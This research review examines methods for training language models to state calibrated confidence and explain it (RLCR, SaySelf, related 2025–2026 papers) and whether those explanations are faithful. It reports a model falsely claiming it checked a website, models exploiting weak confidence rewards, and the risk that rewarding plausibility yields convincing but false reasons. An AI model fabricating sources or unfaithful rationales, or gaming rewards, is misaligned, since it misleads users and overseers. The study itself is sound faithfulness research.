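RLCR's reward depends on the answer and the stated probability, not on whether the analysis identifies the real sources of doubt. The HotpotQA prompt instructs the model to state specific uncertainties, and a separate reward depends on whether the analysis is present and in the right place. Training can still improve the analysis indirectly, because it makes every part of a high-scoring response more likely, including any analysis that helped the model choose a good probability. But a false reason gets the same reward as a true one if it leads to an equally good probability.

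In one of the printed examples, the model was asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, and it gave a wrong name with a confidence of 0.25. It wrote in its analysis that the society's website "or other reliable sources do not provide information on the winner". The model hadn't consulted any website, and Annick Bricaud had won the award. The response scored −0.0625, and it would have scored the same if the model had written that the name was a guess.

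In another example, the problem is to find how many different films five friends saw, some together and some separately. The model adds up everyone's films to get 91 and correctly subtracts 20 for the five films they all saw. But it doesn't subtract another 8 for films that smaller groups shared, so it answers 71 instead of 63. The analysis describes the approach as reasonable, attributes the uncertainty to the phrase "Every other movie they watched was different," and gives a confidence of 0.6.

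This analysis misses the error but could still faithfully explain the 0.6. The model wrote the analysis before the number, so the concern it wrote about the phrase may have lowered its confidence. An analysis can be wrong about the answer but right about what caused the number, or the reverse.

In the Sernas example, the reference answer was "Lithuanian-born French", and the grader accepted only exact matches, so it would have marked "French" wrong. RLCR trains a model to predict whether its answer will pass the grader, and the prompt included the exact-match rule. A well-trained model should therefore be partly unsure about the wording of its answer, but this analysis doesn't mention the wording.

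### Whether the analysis adds information

To test whether the analysis improves the stated probability, Damani and colleagues told the trained model to leave the analysis out. ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 on the other datasets, compared with 0.37 and 0.46 for the model trained only on correctness. About four fifths of the improvement therefore remained without the analysis. The analysis could contribute even less than this suggests, because the model had always written one in training and the unfamiliar format may have raised ECE. Training another model without the analysis from the start would be a fairer comparison.

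They also trained classifiers to predict correctness from the responses. Some were given RLCR responses with the confidence removed, and others were given responses from the model trained only on correctness. The classifiers given RLCR responses did better at 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion the two kinds were about equal. The larger classifier could apparently find the same signs of error in the solution without the analysis. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the analysis, because the two models' reasoning differed too. In the Sernas example, the RLCR model had already written in its reasoning that the paragraphs didn't give his nationality.

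In a third test, the researchers kept an answer fixed and sampled several analyses of it. The confidence stated after each analysis usually varied little. That consistency is reassuring, but the analyses may still have disagreed with each other. If doubt was attributed to an ambiguous phrase in one analysis and to the arithmetic in another, and both ended at 0.6, the particular doubt probably didn't determine the number. Comparing the doubts across samples would be an easy test of faithfulness.

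Damani and colleagues found the model's analyses generic on mathematics, so they tried to improve them with examples. They had DeepSeek-R1 check 500 of the untrained model's solutions, writing in the first person as if it had solved the problems, and fine-tuned the model on these checks before using RLCR. The model's analyses became more specific, and AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.67 to 0.78. The examples probably taught the model to check its work better, but they described DeepSeek-R1's uncertainty about the solutions, so they couldn't teach the model to report its own.

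### Rationales based on disagreement

In *SaySelf*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B on explanations of its own uncertainty. They sampled 100 responses from the model for each of 90,000 HotpotQA questions and grouped the similar ones. GPT-4 then compared one response from each group and summarized, in the first person, why the model was unsure. The confidence label was the share of the 100 responses that fell in the group with the correct answer. After fine-tuning, the model could write these explanations without repeated sampling. In one, it wrote that a shopping center was probably in Letchworth, founded in 1903, but might be in Welwyn Garden City, founded in 1920.

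These rationales should describe how the model's answers actually vary, a standard that RLCR's analyses lack. But Xu and colleagues applied this standard only in the fine-tuning stage. The reinforcement learning that followed used the reward 1 − 2(c − q)², which does not depend on the rationale. A wrong answer with zero confidence also gets the maximum reward, though accuracy on HotpotQA fell only from 37.1% to 35.9% in that stage.

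GPT-4 rated faithfulness from 1 to 10, based on how well the rationales matched fresh samples. The trained model scored 8.3 on HotpotQA, compared with 6.5 for the original model, but it scored lower than the original on a set of yes-or-no questions, 5.5 compared with 5.9. GPT-4's ratings agreed well with people's, but GPT-4 had also written the training rationales, so its ratings may be biased toward their style. The results also call for caution because similar fine-tuning by Kirchhof and colleagues didn't carry over to new questions.

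Leaving the rationales out of training raised the reported calibration error on all six sets of questions. However, the paper's formula defines that error as the average distance between each answer's stated confidence and its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), without grouping answers by confidence. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an average error of 0.42, while stating 100% gives 0.30. Because this measure favors extreme confidence over accurate confidence, the comparison doesn't show that the rationales improved calibration.

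### Training on the number alone

In 2025, *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* described a method that trains a model only on the confidence number it states, not on the solution before it. The researchers sampled ten solutions to each of a set of school mathematics problems and calculated the share that were correct. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to state that share as its confidence after its solution.

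After training, ECE fell from 0.21 to 0.06, AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.81, and accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.3%. Self-checking, such as "let me double-check", appeared in 20% of solutions, as judged by GPT-4.1, up from under 1.5% before training. Solutions with the lowest stated confidence were nearly five times as long as the original model's. Training a model to state its confidence can evidently change the text it writes before the number, even when no example shows what that text should contain.

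A control with random labels helps to separate these effects. ECE was about 0.05 higher than with the right labels but still roughly half the original figure, so much of the gain in calibration came simply from lowering the numbers. The solutions were 49 tokens shorter than with the right labels, which removes most of the 62-token increase, so the longer solutions depended largely on labels that reflected real difficulty.

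This is some of the better evidence that the text a model is trained to write can affect its answer, because the model sometimes found and corrected an error while checking. It isn't clear that the checks explain the stated confidence. A difficult question could cause both the checking and the low confidence, or the checking itself could lead the model to state lower confidence. Deleting the checks and asking for the confidence again, as Yoon and colleagues did with other reasoning traces, would help distinguish these possibilities.

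*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) used similar labels to train Gemma 3 4B on trivia questions. The author registered the method and the criteria for success in advance. To avoid teaching the model false answers, the method used only questions where the model's most common answer was correct. This removed 893 of 2,000 questions, including nearly all those with low labels, and most of the rest were labeled 95%. The model learned to write a high number every time. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%, so the experiment failed by the registered criteria.

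In an unplanned second attempt, the author trained on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. With the labels shuffled it was 0.501, so the improvement depended on correct labels. This only partly fixed the problem, because accuracy again fell to about 50% and the model stated almost only 5% or 95%. Its answers were right 77% of the time when it stated 95% and 22% of the time when it stated 5%. A probe on the original model's activations had already reached 0.837, so the probabilities stated after training still conveyed less information than those activations contained.

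The labels counted *correct* answers, despite the word "self-consistency", so creating them required an answer key. The paper compares the trained model with a ten-sample signal that had an AUROC of 0.999, but that signal also used the key, so it is hardly a fair benchmark.

### Several answers with probabilities

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR to responses that contain several answers. In a medical example, the model lists tuberculosis at 40% and pneumonia and bronchitis at 30% each. The reward is the number of correct answers in the list minus the average squared error of the stated probabilities. The paper mainly compares this model with an RLCR model that answers three separate times.

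On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, the single list contained 0.27 correct answers on average, compared with 0.22 for three separate responses, and used about a third as many tokens. On medical diagnosis, the list contained 0.77 correct answers on average, compared with 0.65 for the separate responses, but its first answer was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a single response. Puri and colleagues also report that the set of answers as a whole was better calibrated.

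A list like this explains part of a stated confidence, because it shows where the rest of the probability goes. Every alternative and its probability affect the reward, unlike the free-form analysis in RLCR. But the training compares them with the correct answers, not with what the model would otherwise have answered, so the list can be accurate without describing the model's own range of answers. The list also doesn't include the evidence that made tuberculosis more likely than pneumonia.

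### What an explanation would have to match

These methods train stated confidence to match either correctness or the model's own uncertainty. RLCR and the methods that train only on the number use correctness. Others use the model's own uncertainty. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* adds hedges that match how much the model's sampled answers vary, while trying to leave the answers unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) rewards numbers that match the model's intrinsic confidence, then rewrites them as hedges in a separate step. A model that wrongly answers Toulouse every time should state a low number if it is trained to match correctness, but a high one if it is trained to match its own uncertainty.

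Neither standard is enough for an explanation, which must also identify what produced the number. *RL-ARC* (2026) comes a little closer by including confidence in the reasoning as well as in the answer. The reasoning confidence is meant to reflect whether the reasoning is correct, but correct reasoning can still be unrelated to the stated number.

The planted-weights experiment shows that training a model on true self-reports can work when researchers know what is true because they planted the weights. For ordinary forecasts, researchers could estimate what influenced the model by changing the evidence. If the prompt contained five articles, they would run the model once with all five and once with each article removed, then reward explanations that cite the articles whose removal changed the forecast most. Repeating each version three times would take 18 runs per question, and the article-removal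 study suggests that the estimates would still be very noisy.

A model could also earn this reward by learning which kinds of article usually matter, as an outside reader might. To reward more than that, the training would have to include influences that general knowledge can't predict, such as an irrelevant anchor that moves some forecasts and not others.

### Whether plausible explanations would be harder to catch

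Rewarding explanations that a judge finds convincing would take much less work, but a model could learn to write more convincing reasons that are no truer. Tan and colleagues' results show that models can exploit a badly designed confidence reward, although they don't always do so. When Damani and colleagues used another reward with the same weakness, the model's accuracy collapsed on a simple prediction task but not on HotpotQA. A collapse like that is fairly easy to notice, but a persuasive false reason would change neither accuracy nor calibration.

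Gani and colleagues provide the closest evidence of a model's text diverging from its internal state. After training on reasoning traces, their models sounded more hesitant but were no less confident internally. That training imitated text and didn't reward plausibility. Its effect also varied, since another model trained on such traces was more decisive than its teacher and more faithful on one of two sets of questions. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), answers that depended more on reasoning steps other than those expected to support them tended to be more uncertain, which adds to the earlier concern about explanations from an unsure model.

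There is also evidence that training can help. With both the planted weights and the accurate confidence labels, the researchers used a training target they had set or measured, rather than a judge's opinion of the text.

Researchers could directly test the effect of rewarding plausible explanations by training two copies of a model with RLCR and adding a judge's rating of the analysis to the reward for only one. They could then remove evidence from the prompts and check whether each copy's analyses named the evidence that affected its confidence. If the copy rewarded for its ratings wrote analyses that read better but named fewer of the real influences, rewarding plausibility would have made the explanations less faithful. Human readers would probably miss the change, but the removal test could still detect it unless the developer had also trained the model to pass that test.
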